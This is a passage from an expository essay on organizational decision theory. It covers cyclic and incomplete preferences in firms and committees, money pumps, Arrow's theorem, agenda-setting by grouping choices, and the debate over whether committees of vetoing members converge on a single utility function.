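Because of this tension, a firm may have good reason to let its decisions keep changing for a while. In the simulations of *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, which compared three ways of organizing a firm, firms with pervasive interdependence did best in the long run if they first let two divisions decide independently and later brought the decisions back together, though they did worse in the short run than firms that were centralized from the start. The stronger the interdependence, the longer the best period of separation tended to be. Someone who watched only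 the early periods would see a firm that keeps changing its decisions, even though it is organized in the way that led to the best long-run performance.

More ability at the lower levels does not always mean more movement. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006) describe an industrial computing company whose senior executives set off a burst of innovation by restricting how widely their subordinates explored. The arithmetic above assumes a CEO who approves everything, so it is not a general law about capable managers.

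### Is the oscillation a preference cycle?

If each move counts as a preference for the new configuration over the old one, the help-line firm prefers 11 to 00 and 00 to 11. No utility function over configurations fits both preferences, but nobody in the firm ever chose between 00 and 11.

| Who chose, and where | Options as the head saw them | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A at 00 | 00 or 10 | 10 |
| B at 00 | 00 or 01 | 01 |
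| A at 11 | 11 or 01 | 01 |
| B at 11 | 11 or 10 | 10 |

All four choices fit the ranking 01, 10, 00, 11. But each head was mistaken about what the other department would do, so neither got the option they had chosen, and the firm ended up in a configuration neither had considered. If asked to choose between 00 and 11, both heads would pick 00 every time.

One could object that the two departments together can bring about any of the four configurations, so the firm as a whole faces the same four options in every period. It picks 11 in one period and 00 in the next. That looks even less coherent than a cycle, because the firm chooses differently from the same options, and both times it passes over two that everyone in it considers better.

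This describes the firm's behaviour correctly, but no person or committee in the firm was presented with those four options. The outcome came from two separate decisions that nobody considered together until both had taken effect. The firm's procedure is incoherent, as it was for the product line and the sales force, but that doesn't mean anyone in the firm prefers 11 to 00.

The heads' mistake is still a fault in their beliefs. A head who still expects the other department to stay put after it has moved in each of a hundred periods is ignoring the evidence. The heads could correct this mistake without changing their preferences.

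### Paying for a round trip

Suppose a contractor charges 0.1 for opening or closing a help line. The heads still want to move, because each expects to gain at least 0.3. The firm goes from 00 to 11 and back, pays 0.4 for the four changes, and then repeats the cycle. Over the two periods it earns 0.7 before fees and 0.3 after them, when it could have earned 0.8 by staying at 00. At a fee of 0.25 per change, the heads would still agree to every move, and the firm would pay more in fees than it earned.

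This earns the contractor money just as a money pump would. The academic who paid $60 to get her first job offer back lost money in the same pattern, but at each swap she knew what she would receive and preferred it. The department heads pay for something they don't get. If the contractor told each head what the other department had just ordered, one of them could cancel and the payments would stop. A firm can therefore be exploited indefinitely even though no one in it has cyclic preferences.

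The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz discuss a related case in *The Puzzle of the Hats* (2010). Three people in a dark room have the same initial beliefs and goals. Each wears a hat whose colour, black or white, was decided by a fair coin toss. The chance that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4, so $3 is a fair price for a bet that pays $4 if they are not. The group buys this bet from a bookmaker.

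Then the light goes on, and each person sees the other two hats but not their own. With only two colours, at least two of the three hats must match, so at least one person sees two hats of the same colour. For that person, the chance that the hats are not all alike has dropped to 1/2, and $2 looks like a fair price for the bet. If the bookmaker buys it back at that price, the group has lost $1 whatever the colours are, though each person seems to have acted reasonably on what they knew.

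Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that the argument for a sure loss is flawed, because it assumes that a rational person will trade at any price that matches their own probabilities and ignores how the trade depends on what the others do. Suppose someone sees two matching hats and expects anyone else who sees a match to offer to sell. If the hats are not all alike, she is the only one who sees a match, so the trade happens only if she offers, and it costs the group $2 (it receives $2 and later owes $4). If they are all alike, all three people see a match and the bookmaker needs only one seller, so her offer makes no difference. Her offer can therefore only lose the group money, $1 on average. She should refuse to sell, even though she still thinks the chance that the hats are all alike is 1/2.

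So a group of this kind can protect itself if each member asks when their own decision will matter. The department heads need to ask the same question, but their problem is harder in one respect. The hat wearers can all follow the same rule and refuse, whereas the firm does well only if one department acts and the other doesn't. Even if each head reasons perfectly about the other, they may still need a way to settle which of them will open the line. If both can see the whole landscape, the higher payoff at 01 makes the choice obvious. In a larger firm, heads who have looked only at their own department's alternatives may not know that 01 exists.

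### Does the cause of the loss matter?

Someone could accept all of this and still object that the distinction between a bad ranking and a bad forecast makes no practical difference. Cyclic preferences are usually considered a problem because they cost the agent money. The help-line firm loses money just as reliably, and a competitor can take its customers in either case. On this view, if exploitability is what matters, we should call the firm incoherent.

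The reply is right that the loss is real, that the firm's owners have the same reason to stop it, and that good intentions don't excuse it. But if "exploitable" and "incoherent" meant the same thing, a collector who buys a convincing forgery would have incoherent preferences. It would also be false that exploitable agents have no consistent ranking of outcomes, because the two department heads have one and the firm is still paying the contractor.

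The cause also determines what would end the loss. The academic has to give up at least one of her preferences, and the other two don't determine which. The heads can keep all of theirs and take turns, toss coins or announce their plans. The firm then settles at 0.7 or 0.8 with its ranking unchanged. Greater ability is less certain to help, because heads who can assess more alternatives will more often find something to change in the same period, still without knowing each other's next move.

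## Conflicting goals, cyclic choices and inconsistent trade-offs

When two departments want different things, a firm can keep cycling through the same choices even if each department head knows exactly what the other will do. Suppose department A runs a firm's budget brand and department B runs its premium brand. Each department chooses a plain package (0) or a patterned one (1). The budget brand sells best when it looks like the premium one, so A wants the packages to match, but B wants them to differ.

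| Configuration | Packages | A's payoff | B's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | both plain | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 01 | only premium patterned | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 11 | both patterned | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | only budget patterned | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The firm's payoff is the average of the other two. Each head considers only their own department (w = 0), and the CEO approves whatever they propose.

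### Four changes and back to the start

The firm starts at 00, where both packages are plain. B switches to a patterned package, which raises its payoff from 0.1 to 0.9. A copies the pattern, and its payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.8. B then returns to plain, raising its payoff from 0.2 to 0.5. A follows, again going from 0.2 to 0.8, which brings the firm back to 00. The cycle repeats because no configuration suits both heads.

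The remedies that settled the help-line firm don't work here. In any configuration, only one head wants to move, so the firm goes through the same cycle whether the heads take turns or decide at the same time. Tossing coins only makes the cycle take longer. Announcing decisions changes nothing, because each head who moves already correctly expects the other to stay put for that period.

At every step, the head in charge chose between the present configuration and a new one, and got the one they chose. The firm's decision procedure therefore chose 01 over 00, 11 over 01, 10 over 11, and 00 over 10. These preferences are cyclic, so no utility function over configurations fits them. By contrast, nobody in the help-line firm had ever chosen between the two configurations that kept alternating.

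Suppose a printer charges a department 0.1 for each change to the department's package. The smallest gain from any change is 0.3, so the heads still make all four changes, and the firm pays 0.4 per cycle to return to the package it started with.

The heads would keep cycling even if they looked further ahead, because each does better by continuing, given what the other does. B knows that A will copy its package one period later, but B still averages 0.425 per period over a lap, or 0.375 after fees, compared with 0.2 if it stopped at 11. A averages 0.45 after fees, compared with 0.2 if it let the packages differ.

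The departments could do better by agreement. Suppose the firm spends two periods at 01 and then two at 11, with A making both changes. Over four periods A gets 1.8 after fees, the same as on the lap, while B's total rises from 1.5 to 2.2. The lap is therefore a dominated strategy by the departments' own preferences. The agreement would be hard to enforce, because A loses 0.6 per period whenever it goes back to 01, and B has to accept matching packages half the time. It also complicates the test for coherence, because the firm would still keep returning to configurations it has left, and an observer who looks only at configurations would call this plan incoherent too.

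### Whose preferences are cyclic?

If a designer set up the firm to maximize the average payoff, the designer can rank all four configurations. By that ranking, the firm merely performs poorly, because it averages about 0.46 over a lap before fees and could get 0.55 by staying at 01.

| Whose preferences | Ranking, best to worst | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's | 01, 11, 00, 10 | Coherent, but the firm's behaviour is suboptimal |
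| Head A's | 00 and 11 tied, then 01 and 10 tied | Coherent, and fits both of A's changes |
| Head B's | 01, 10, 11, 00 | Coherent, and fits both of B's changes |
| The decision procedure's | None | Cyclic |

The last row describes how the firm decides, as it did for the product line and the sales force. The heads themselves disagree, like two flatmates who keep resetting a thermostat, but neither has cyclic preferences, so arguing with either about the logic of their preferences would achieve nothing.

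Changing the heads' incentives can stop the cycle even if they still disagree. If each head gives weight w to the other's payoff, B leaves 11 only if its gain of 0.3 exceeds w times A's loss of 0.6, so B stays when w is above 0.5. A leaves 01 only if its gain of 0.6 exceeds w times B's loss of 0.7, so the firm settles at 01, the best configuration, only when w is above about 0.86. Between these two values, the firm stops cycling but settles at 11, with a suboptimal payoff of 0.50.

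### Attending to one goal at a time

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argue that real firms seldom resolve the conflicts among their goals. Instead, a firm sets an acceptable level for each goal and attends to different goals at different times. A firm under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy its customers is likely to do one and then the other. It can avoid deciding how much of one goal to give up for the other as long as nobody considers both at once.

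Whether this amounts to cyclic preferences depends on why attention shifts. If a factory abandons its steady schedule because orders have piled up, its circumstances have changed, and returning to the schedule later is no more incoherent than selling coats again in winter. If attention shifts while everything else stays the same, a single manager can take a firm through the same kind of cycle as the two heads of packaging did.

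Acceptable levels can also stop a cycle. Suppose A looks for a change only when it has less than 0.2, and B only when it has less than 0.5. A firm that starts at 00 then moves to 01 and stays there. But a firm that starts at 11 settles at 10, which has the lowest average payoff of the four, so modest goals can make a firm stable even when it does poorly at what its designer wanted.

### Majorities that prefer in a circle

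Handing every decision to one committee doesn't guarantee consistency either. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose one manager ranks three plans X, Y, Z from best to worst, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Majorities of two to one then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

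Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. *Modularity and Optimality in Social Choice* (Amendola and Settepanella, 2018) lists the conditions he set for a rule that combines individual rankings into a group ranking. The rule must produce a complete and transitive ranking whatever the members' own rankings are. If every member prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how members rank those two, and the rule must not simply copy one member's ranking. No rule satisfies all of these conditions when there are at least three options. According to Amendola and Settepanella, the usual response is to stop requiring transitivity.

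The theorem does not apply to the designer's average because the average uses the sizes of the departments' payoffs as well as their order. If B's payoff at 01 fell from 0.9 to 0.7, B's ranking would stay the same, but the firm's average at 01 would drop to 0.45 and 11 would become the best configuration. The designer gets a coherent ranking by assuming that a gain of 0.1 for A is worth exactly as much as a gain of 0.1 for B, which neither department head has agreed to.

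Arrow's theorem implies that no rule of this kind can guarantee that a committee won't go in circles, but it doesn't imply that every committee will.

### Deciding some choices together and others separately

A group can often avoid a cycle by not comparing every option with every other. In *Social choice among complex objects*, Marengo and Settepanella (2012) model a group that votes on several interdependent choices. The group's agenda is a list of "objects", each a set of choices that the group decides together. The group votes for the best combination of choices in the first object, holding all other choices fixed, then moves on to the next object. It repeats the agenda until nothing changes or it enters a cycle.

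Their running example is a group of friends planning an evening. The friends choose between a restaurant (0) and the movies (1), between 8pm (0) and 10pm (1), and between driving (0) and walking (1). In one version, a majority prefers 000 to every other evening except 011, and 011 to every other evening except 101. Majority preferences then form a cycle, with 011 preferred to 000, 000 to 101, and 101 to 011. If the friends vote on complete evenings, they never settle, because every evening loses to some other.

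Now suppose they decide the place and time together, and the transport separately. From 011, they compare the four evenings that involve walking and choose 101. They then vote on transport and choose to drive, which gives 100. With driving settled, they vote again on place and time and choose 000. After that, neither vote changes anything, because the only evening that beats 000 is 011, which differs in both time and transport, and the friends never vote on those two together.

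| What the friends decide together | Where they stop | What a majority would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | 000 | 011 |
| Time and transport | 011 | 101 |
| Nothing (three separate votes) | 000 or 011, depending on the start | 011 or 101 |
| Everything | Nowhere | Always something else |

The friends' preferences are the same in every row. Whoever groups the choices can therefore decide whether the evening starts at 8pm or 10pm, even though every vote is democratic. Marengo and Settepanella argue that this power is in some sense stronger than the power to set the order of votes. The order can affect which stopping point a group reaches, but not which stopping points exist.

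Grouping choices into objects breaks a cycle by making one of its steps impossible. In a single vote, the group can move only between configurations that differ within one object. If a step changes two choices at once, putting them in separate objects rules it out. Marengo and Settepanella prove that if every cycle in a set contains such a step, some grouping of the choices prevents the group from ending up in any of those cycles. Voting on each choice separately always works, though larger objects may also work.

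The exceptions are cycles in which every step changes only one choice. Some of these can still be broken, but Marengo and Settepanella give an example that can't (00, 01, 11, 10), and the packaging firm follows the same cycle. If the firm decides its two choices separately, every step is still possible. Deciding them together by the same pairwise preferences doesn't help either, since every configuration still loses to the next. So merging the two departments wouldn't be enough, because the merged department would also need some way to weigh one brand against the other.

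### Fewer cycles, more places to stop

Amendola and Settepanella estimated how much separate votes help by generating a million random sets of majority preferences for each number of choices. In effect, they tossed a coin for each pair of configurations to decide which one the majority preferred.

| Yes-or-no choices | Chance that one configuration beats all others | Chance of a stopping point with separate votes |
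|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 6% | 77% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 70% |
| 8 | Practically none | 64% |

The figure of 87.5% can be checked by counting. Two yes-or-no choices give four pairs of configurations that differ in one choice, and so 2^4 = 16 possible patterns of preference between them. In two of the 16, the preferences form a cycle and the group has no stopping point. In two others, it has two stopping points.

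When a coin toss decides each comparison, a configuration of n choices has a 1/2^n chance of beating all n of its neighbours and so being a stopping point. There are 2^n configurations, so the average number of stopping points is exactly one for any n. An NK firm with six choices and maximum interdependence has about nine local peaks on average (64/7). It has more because a configuration that beats one neighbour on payoff probably has a high payoff, and so will probably beat the others too, whereas the coin tosses are independent.

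A firm that follows a single payoff can therefore get stuck in many places, but it always has at least one stopping point. A group with six choices and random majority preferences has no stopping point about 35% of the time.

Real majority votes are less erratic than coin tosses because each voter has a ranking. If a coin toss decided between each pair of three options, there would be no overall winner 25% of the time. If a large electorate voted on each pair instead, with each voter ranking the three options at random, the figure would be about 9%.

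*Decidability and manipulability in social choice* (Amendola, Marengo and Settepanella, 2012) describes a trade-off in voting on smaller objects. The group is more likely to reach a decision, but the decision depends more on where the group started and who arranged the votes. Marengo and Pasquali (2010) found in *The construction of choice* that regrouping can create cycles as well as remove them.

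Even a well-meaning organizer might not know which grouping to choose. In *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, Marengo and Dosi consider the easier case in which everyone shares one measure of success, and point out that finding the best way to divide a problem is harder than solving it.

### Stable policies without coherent preferences

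Political scientists had already noticed that an institution's rules can produce stability when voters' preferences alone do not. In a 1979 model of majority voting, Kenneth Shepsle gave separate bodies authority over separate issues and limited the amendments anyone could propose. As Amendola and colleagues explain, these restrictions reduce the outcomes voters can reach and can rule out cycles. Shepsle called the stable outcomes structure-induced equilibria.

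His restrictions come from legal and organizational rules about who may propose what. In Marengo and Settepanella's model, they come from how someone bundles the choices, and the group compares every combination within a bundle. In both models, a policy can survive because nobody can vote for the alternative that would beat it.

A stable joint policy is therefore weak evidence of coherent preferences. The friends could drive to the restaurant at 8pm every week for years, although a majority would rather walk there at 10pm. This would end once someone proposed voting on time and transport together. They might then move to 011, and someone else might propose voting on place and time together. A firm that has kept the same policy for years may have settled its disagreements, or it may only have assigned them to separate committees.

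### Voting on NK landscapes

Coherent preferences do not guarantee good results. In *Democracy on Rugged Landscapes*, Nunley (2026) simulated 100 citizens who vote on 25 shared laws. Each citizen has 25 fixed personal traits, and the payoff from a law can depend on these traits and on other laws. In each round, the citizens vote on four proposals for two randomly chosen laws, including one to leave both laws as they are.

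Nunley compared nine voting rules, varying K from 1 to 20 and the extent to which laws interact with personal traits, with 1,000 runs for each combination. No rule was best everywhere. On smooth landscapes, with K up to 3, the highest average payoff usually came from score voting, which adds up the citizens' payoffs for each proposal and picks the highest total. For K between about 8 and 14, the best rule was generally the Borda count, in which citizens rank the proposals and each rank earns a fixed number of points. At the highest values of K, the best rule was often STAR voting, which finds the two proposals with the highest totals and then picks the one that more citizens prefer.

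Under score voting, the average payoff can never fall, because the citizens can always keep the present laws. Apart from ties, the group can't return to laws it has abandoned, and its choices all fit one utility function, the average. The Borda count and STAR can each select a proposal that lowers the average, yet on rugged landscapes they ended with higher averages than score voting did.

Nunley attributes these differences to how much information about the citizens' preferences each rule uses. Another possible reason is that score voting stops at local peaks, which the other rules sometimes leave by accepting a temporary loss. *Temporarily Divide to Conquer* reports a similar benefit from letting divisions decide separately for a while. Nunley's results don't show which explanation is right or how often each rule leads to cycles, and Nunley assumes that citizens never vote strategically.

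### Different prices for the same benefit

An organization can also make inconsistent choices without reversing a decision. Suppose one hospital ward spends $2 million on equipment that saves one life, while another turns down a $2 million screening programme that would save four. If the hospital paid for the screening instead of the equipment, it would save three more lives for the same money.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a hospital with a fixed budget to explain the link between coherent choices and consistent trade-offs. If no reallocation of the budget could save more lives, the hospital is acting as if it had a single price for a life. It buys the treatments that save lives for less than that price and leaves the ones that cost more. This is true even if the administrator finds it distasteful to put a price on a life.

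No single dollar value of a life is consistent with both wards' choices. If v is the value of a life in millions of dollars, buying the equipment requires v to be at least 2, but rejecting the screening requires 4v to be at most 2, so v is at most 0.5.

The hospital's choices are both incoherent and inefficient because it could save more lives at the same cost. Every utility function that prefers doing so ranks the alternative above the hospital's current spending, so people who disagree about what a life is worth can still agree that the hospital should move the money. By contrast, a firm stuck at 000 was only suboptimal, because some other utility function over configurations could rank 000 highest.

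This verdict applies to the hospital as a whole. Each ward might apply its own price consistently, and neither can correct the mismatch if it controls only its own budget. The wards might even value a life equally, if the second ward rejected the screening only because it had no money left. The fault would then lie in how the hospital set the budgets, and no one's values would need to change.

In 1995, Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected cost estimates for 587 life-saving measures in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was about $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. At these medians, the money that saves one year of life through toxin control would save almost 150 years through medicine. Tengs and John Graham later estimated that moving money to the most cost-effective of 185 measures could roughly double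 the number of lives saved.

The figures are strong evidence that the country could have saved more lives for the same money, but much weaker evidence that any one decision-maker had incoherent preferences and valued the same life at two different prices. Hospitals, insurers, regulators and private companies paid for different measures, and none of them could reallocate the whole budget. Some measures may also have had benefits besides longer lives, such as cleaner rivers.

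### Good choices that fit no single price

An efficient hospital's choices may not fit a single price per life if it can't fund part of a programme. Suppose it has $10 million. One programme costs $6 million and saves seven lives, and two others each cost $5 million and save five lives. The hospital saves the most lives by funding the two smaller programmes, which together save ten. It then pays $1 million per life while turning down a programme that costs about $0.86 million per life, so an auditor who compared only the cost per life would wrongly suspect waste.

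Something similar can happen when an organization has two goals. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), where the numbers measure success at the first and second goals. If the first goal gets a weight of q and the second 1 − q, the options have weighted sums of q, 1 − q and 0.4. Either q or 1 − q is at least 0.5, so no weights make the third option score highest. Economists would say that it has no supporting weights.

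Yet neither of the other options dominates the third, because each scores 0 on one of the goals. Only a lottery does better on both goals, such as a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which has an expected score of 0.5 on each, compared with 0.4 for the third option. If an organization can use lotteries, any option that no lottery beats on both goals has supporting weights. Without lotteries, an option can lack supporting weights even though no available option dominates it.

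Whether choosing the third option over the lottery is incoherent depends on what the numbers represent. If they are the expected utilities of two departments, both departments prefer the lottery, and a firm that picks (0.4, 0.4) overrides a unanimous preference. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the members and the group all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group respects unanimous preferences, then the group must maximize a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

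But the numbers might instead be amounts of profit and growth, and a single manager might care only about whichever is smaller. The third option, (0.4, 0.4), then has a utility of 0.4. The other two each have a utility of 0, and so does any lottery between them, since every outcome leaves the firm with either no profit or no growth. This manager maximizes expected utility by choosing the third option. That choice is consistent with a coherent ranking, although not with maximizing a weighted sum of profit and growth.

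With supporting weights, we can also criticize the packaging firm without assuming that the two brands matter equally. If A's payoff gets more than about 54% of the weight, 11 is the best configuration, and if it gets less, 01 is. No weights make 10 the best, and 00 ties for best only if B gets no weight. Even a designer who didn't know how to weigh the two brands could therefore say that the firm spends half of each cycle in the wrong configurations, 10 and 00.

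## Vetoes, gaps in preference and dependence on the starting point

The packaging firm stops cycling through the same configurations if each department can veto changes. Suppose either department head may propose any new configuration, including one that changes both packages at once, and the firm adopts it only if at least one department gains and neither loses.

The firm can then move from 00, where both packages are plain, to 11. A keeps its 0.8, and B's payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The firm can also move from 10 to 01, which leaves A at 0.2 and raises B from 0.5 to 0.9. One department or the other vetoes every other change.

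| Pair | Better for A | Better for B | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 11 | Tied | 11 | Moves to 11 |
| 10 and 01 | Tied | 01 | Moves to 01 |
| 11 and 01 | 11 | 01 | Keeps what it has |
| 11 and 10 | 11 | 10 | Keeps what it has |
| 00 and 01 | 00 | 01 | Keeps what it has |
| 00 and 10 | 00 | 10 | Keeps what it has |

So the firm ends at 11 if it starts at 00 or 11, and at 01 if it starts at 10 or 01. It never moves between these end points, because A would lose 0.6 by going from 11 to 01 and B would lose 0.7 by going from 01 to 11.

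### Why a gap is not a tie

Suppose a utility function describes this firm and gives equal numbers to any two configurations it won't exchange. Then 01 must have the same utility as both 00 and 11, which makes 00 and 11 equal. But the firm always leaves 00 for 11. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) use the same test in *Why Not Subagents?*, where they call preferences strongly incomplete when an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them.

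The gaps in the firm's preferences show up only in the moves it refuses. The average payoff fits both moves the firm makes, but it fails because it also predicts a move from 11 to 01, which the firm refuses.

No money pump works against this firm. Every change it accepts raises the sum of the two departments' payoffs, so it can never return to a configuration it has left. An outsider could charge B a little under 0.1 for the move from 00 to 11 and still leave B better off, but would then have nothing more to sell.

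Individuals may get stuck for the same reason. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, uses incomplete preferences to explain why people tend to keep what they already have and why they put off choosing.

### Two reasons for staying at 11

An active CEO also has a veto, but she bases it on one complete ranking, the firm's average payoff. Suppose her veto replaces the departments' vetoes, and each department head still proposes changes only to their own package.

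From 00, B proposes 01, and the CEO approves because the average rises from 0.45 to 0.55. A then proposes 11, which she rejects because the average would fall to 0.50. From 10, the firm goes to 00 and then to 01. But if it starts at 11, it stays there. B proposes 10, which the CEO rejects because it would lower the average to 0.35. She would approve 01, but only A can make that change, and A doesn't propose it because A would be worse off.

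The CEO's firm and the firm with two vetoes can therefore both be stuck at 11 with identical payoffs, and in both the end point depends on the start. If someone proposes 01, the CEO accepts at once, but in the firm with two vetoes A refuses every time. The CEO's firm was suboptimal by her own ranking because too few proposals reached her, as when the help-line firm's CEO could only accept or reject a whole package. More search wouldn't help the firm with two vetoes, since both heads already know all four configurations.

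The second firm is still suboptimal by the designer's average, but its own procedure doesn't rank 01 against 11, so the procedure's preferences are incomplete.

### Committees and markets that maximize nothing

Wentworth originally thought such committees were a better model of many systems than a single utility maximizer. According to *Why Not Subagents?*, he started by asking what utility function the world's financial markets maximize. Traders compete away the easy profits, so a market is hard to exploit, and the usual coherence arguments seem to imply that it must be maximizing something. He concluded at the time that a market of utility maximizers could be impossible to exploit without having a utility function of its own.

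Suppose a market contains 12 pounds of coffee and 12 pounds of tea. Ann always spends two thirds of her wealth on coffee and the rest on tea, and Ben does the opposite. If Ann owns 80% of the wealth, a pound of coffee trades for 1.5 pounds of tea. If Ben owns 80%, it trades for two thirds of a pound of tea. Someone in the market will accept an outsider's offer of an ounce of coffee for an ounce of tea in the first case but not in the second. The market holds the same goods in both cases, so no utility function over the totals explains both responses.

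Market outcomes with the same totals can still differ in who owns what, and including ownership in the description removes the apparent inconsistency. The gaps in preference remain, because Ann won't give her wealth to Ben for nothing and Ben won't give his to Ann. The market therefore never moves, in either direction, between a distribution that favors Ann and one that favors Ben.

Wentworth also argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be viewed as a committee of utility maximizers. If there are finitely many options and the preferences are transitive and free of cycles, such a committee is easy to construct by assigning one member to each complete ranking that agrees with the system's preferences. If the system prefers X to Y, all the members do too. If there is a gap between X and Y, some members rank X higher and others rank Y higher, so at least one member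 vetoes the exchange in each direction.

A smaller committee is usually enough. Two members are enough for the packaging firm, with A's payoffs as one utility function and B's as the other. The construction describes only behaviour. A manager who can't decide between profit and growth acts like a committee of two, but this doesn't show that the manager's mind has two corresponding parts.

### What a gap can cost

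The firm with two vetoes is safe because it refuses every exchange it can't rank. Suppose it accepts such exchanges instead. Someone offers it 01 in place of 11, and it accepts because neither is better by both departments' standards. It then accepts 00 in place of 01 for the same reason. A is back at 0.8, but B has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1.

The firm will willingly return from 00 to 11, which both heads consider at least as good. An outsider could charge B 0.05 for that step and start again. Gaps can therefore cause the same kind of loss as cycles if the firm fills them carelessly.

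The firm avoids this if it follows Thornley's rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It may go from 11 to 01, but it then refuses 00, because 00 is worse than the 11 it gave up. It can still go back to 11, and so alternate between 11 and 01 for as long as switching is free. Once there is a fee for switching, the firm will pay for the first switch at most, because going back would leave it with 11 minus a fee, which is worse than the 11 it had before.

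Petersen turned this idea into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences leave it free to choose. The careless firm is not opportunistic, but it is unexploitable because nothing in its preferences forced it to leave 11.

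The theorems build on a choice rule that Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. An agent first discards every option it ranks strictly below another. It then discards any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Bradley shows that the rule always leaves at least one option if the preferences are Suzumura consistent, which means no circle of "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict preference.

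Petersen applies a version of the rule to whole plans. At each decision, the agent considers the plans that are still open and that its preferences allow, and picks any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. A firm at 11 that expects offers of 01 and then 00 has three plans, which end at 11, 01 and 00. Ending at 00 is worse than ending at 11, so the firm rejects that plan at the outset and still rejects it after moving to 01, when 11 is no longer available.

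An agent that follows this rule is both unexploitable and opportunistic if its preferences are Suzumura consistent and stay the same over time. This holds even under uncertainty, as long as the agent knows which sequences of offers are possible and how likely they are. If the agent picks a new plan at every step, the result also requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This requirement is unnecessary if the agent reasons backwards from its last decision.

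For cases without chance events, Petersen also proves a limit on how far an agent's choices under this rule can fill the gaps in its preferences. If the options fall into classes so that the agent can compare any two within a class and none across classes, it remains free to choose at least one option from each class, however many unforeseen options turn up. The packaging firm has two classes, {00, 11} and {10, 01}. Its best options are 11 and 01, and the rule never requires it to choose one over the other.

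### Deals that fill the gaps

Wentworth later changed his mind about committees. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with Lorell, argues that members with vetoes gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, and that these agreements push the committee towards a single utility function.

In one example, John and David have to share a pizza. They get several chances to swap it for one with another topping, and each can veto any swap. Both like plain cheese least and sausage most, but they disagree about the toppings in between.

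| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. If they agree beforehand to give up these vetoes, they can make both swaps.

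Suppose that John and David will get only one offer. Either they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If the two cases are equally likely, the deal raises David's expected utility from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2.

The deal is less attractive to David if the second case is three times as likely as the first, because he will probably be the one who gives way. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability that keeps the overall chance of anchovy the same, which is 1/3 here.

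| Agreement | Chance of mushroom | Chance of anchovy | Chance of pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up the veto | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| David gives it up with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The randomized deal turns a 1/4 chance of mushroom into a 1/4 chance of pepperoni and changes nothing else. Both men prefer that, whatever they think of anchovy.

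Wentworth and Lorell argue that some deal of this kind exists whenever preferences are strongly incomplete. The committee ends up with the third option more often if it is more willing to accept it, and less often if it is more willing to leave it, so some pair of probabilities must balance the two effects. A committee that keeps making such deals can stop only when its preferences are no longer strongly incomplete, and they then fit a utility function. They add that a third party could take a share of the gains for arranging the deal. So if a market doesn't already act like a single maximizer, someone can still make money by writing the missing contracts.

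Wentworth and Lorell offer this as a sketch and list several weak points. Bargaining may break down. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no single probability that suits both, although they could bet with each other instead. The members look ahead when they sign the deal but not when they vote on a swap. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this odd combination could still arise if a far-sighted designer, or a process such as evolution, shapes the preferences of short-sighted members.

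For the packaging firm, a lottery between 11 and 01 wouldn't help, because A gets 0.8 at 11 and any chance of 01 would make A worse off. But the departments could bundle this decision with another. Suppose the firm sells a second product, and switching it to matching packages would mean that A gains 0.9 and B loses 0.2. B vetoes that change, and A vetoes the move from 11 to 01 on the first product. If they make both changes together, A gains 0.3 and B gains 0.5.

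Payments between departments would do the same more simply. If the payoffs are profits and the departments may pay each other, B can offer A 0.65 per period to accept 01. A loses 0.6 from the change and B gains 0.7, so the payment leaves both better off. The firm then ends at 01 from every starting point, because any change that raises total profit leaves enough to compensate the loser, and no other change does. The starting point still affects who has to pay. The firm's behaviour fits a single utility function, the designer's average, though neither department head has come to care about that average.

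This also changes how to judge a firm stuck at 11. If the departments can't make payments or enforceable promises, the firm has a gap in its preferences and neither head is passing up a gain. If they can but haven't, both heads are giving up money, and the firm's position is a poor solution by the standards of everyone in it.

### Does the argument need short-sighted members?

Thornley replies that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. John and David refuse anchovy because they compare it only with the mushroom pizza they have. If they knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow, they could accept the anchovy as a step towards it. An agent that plans this way avoids the loss without filling the gaps in its preferences, so it has no reason to sign a contract. An agent that can't foresee the later offer doesn't know it has missed anything,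 so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences either.

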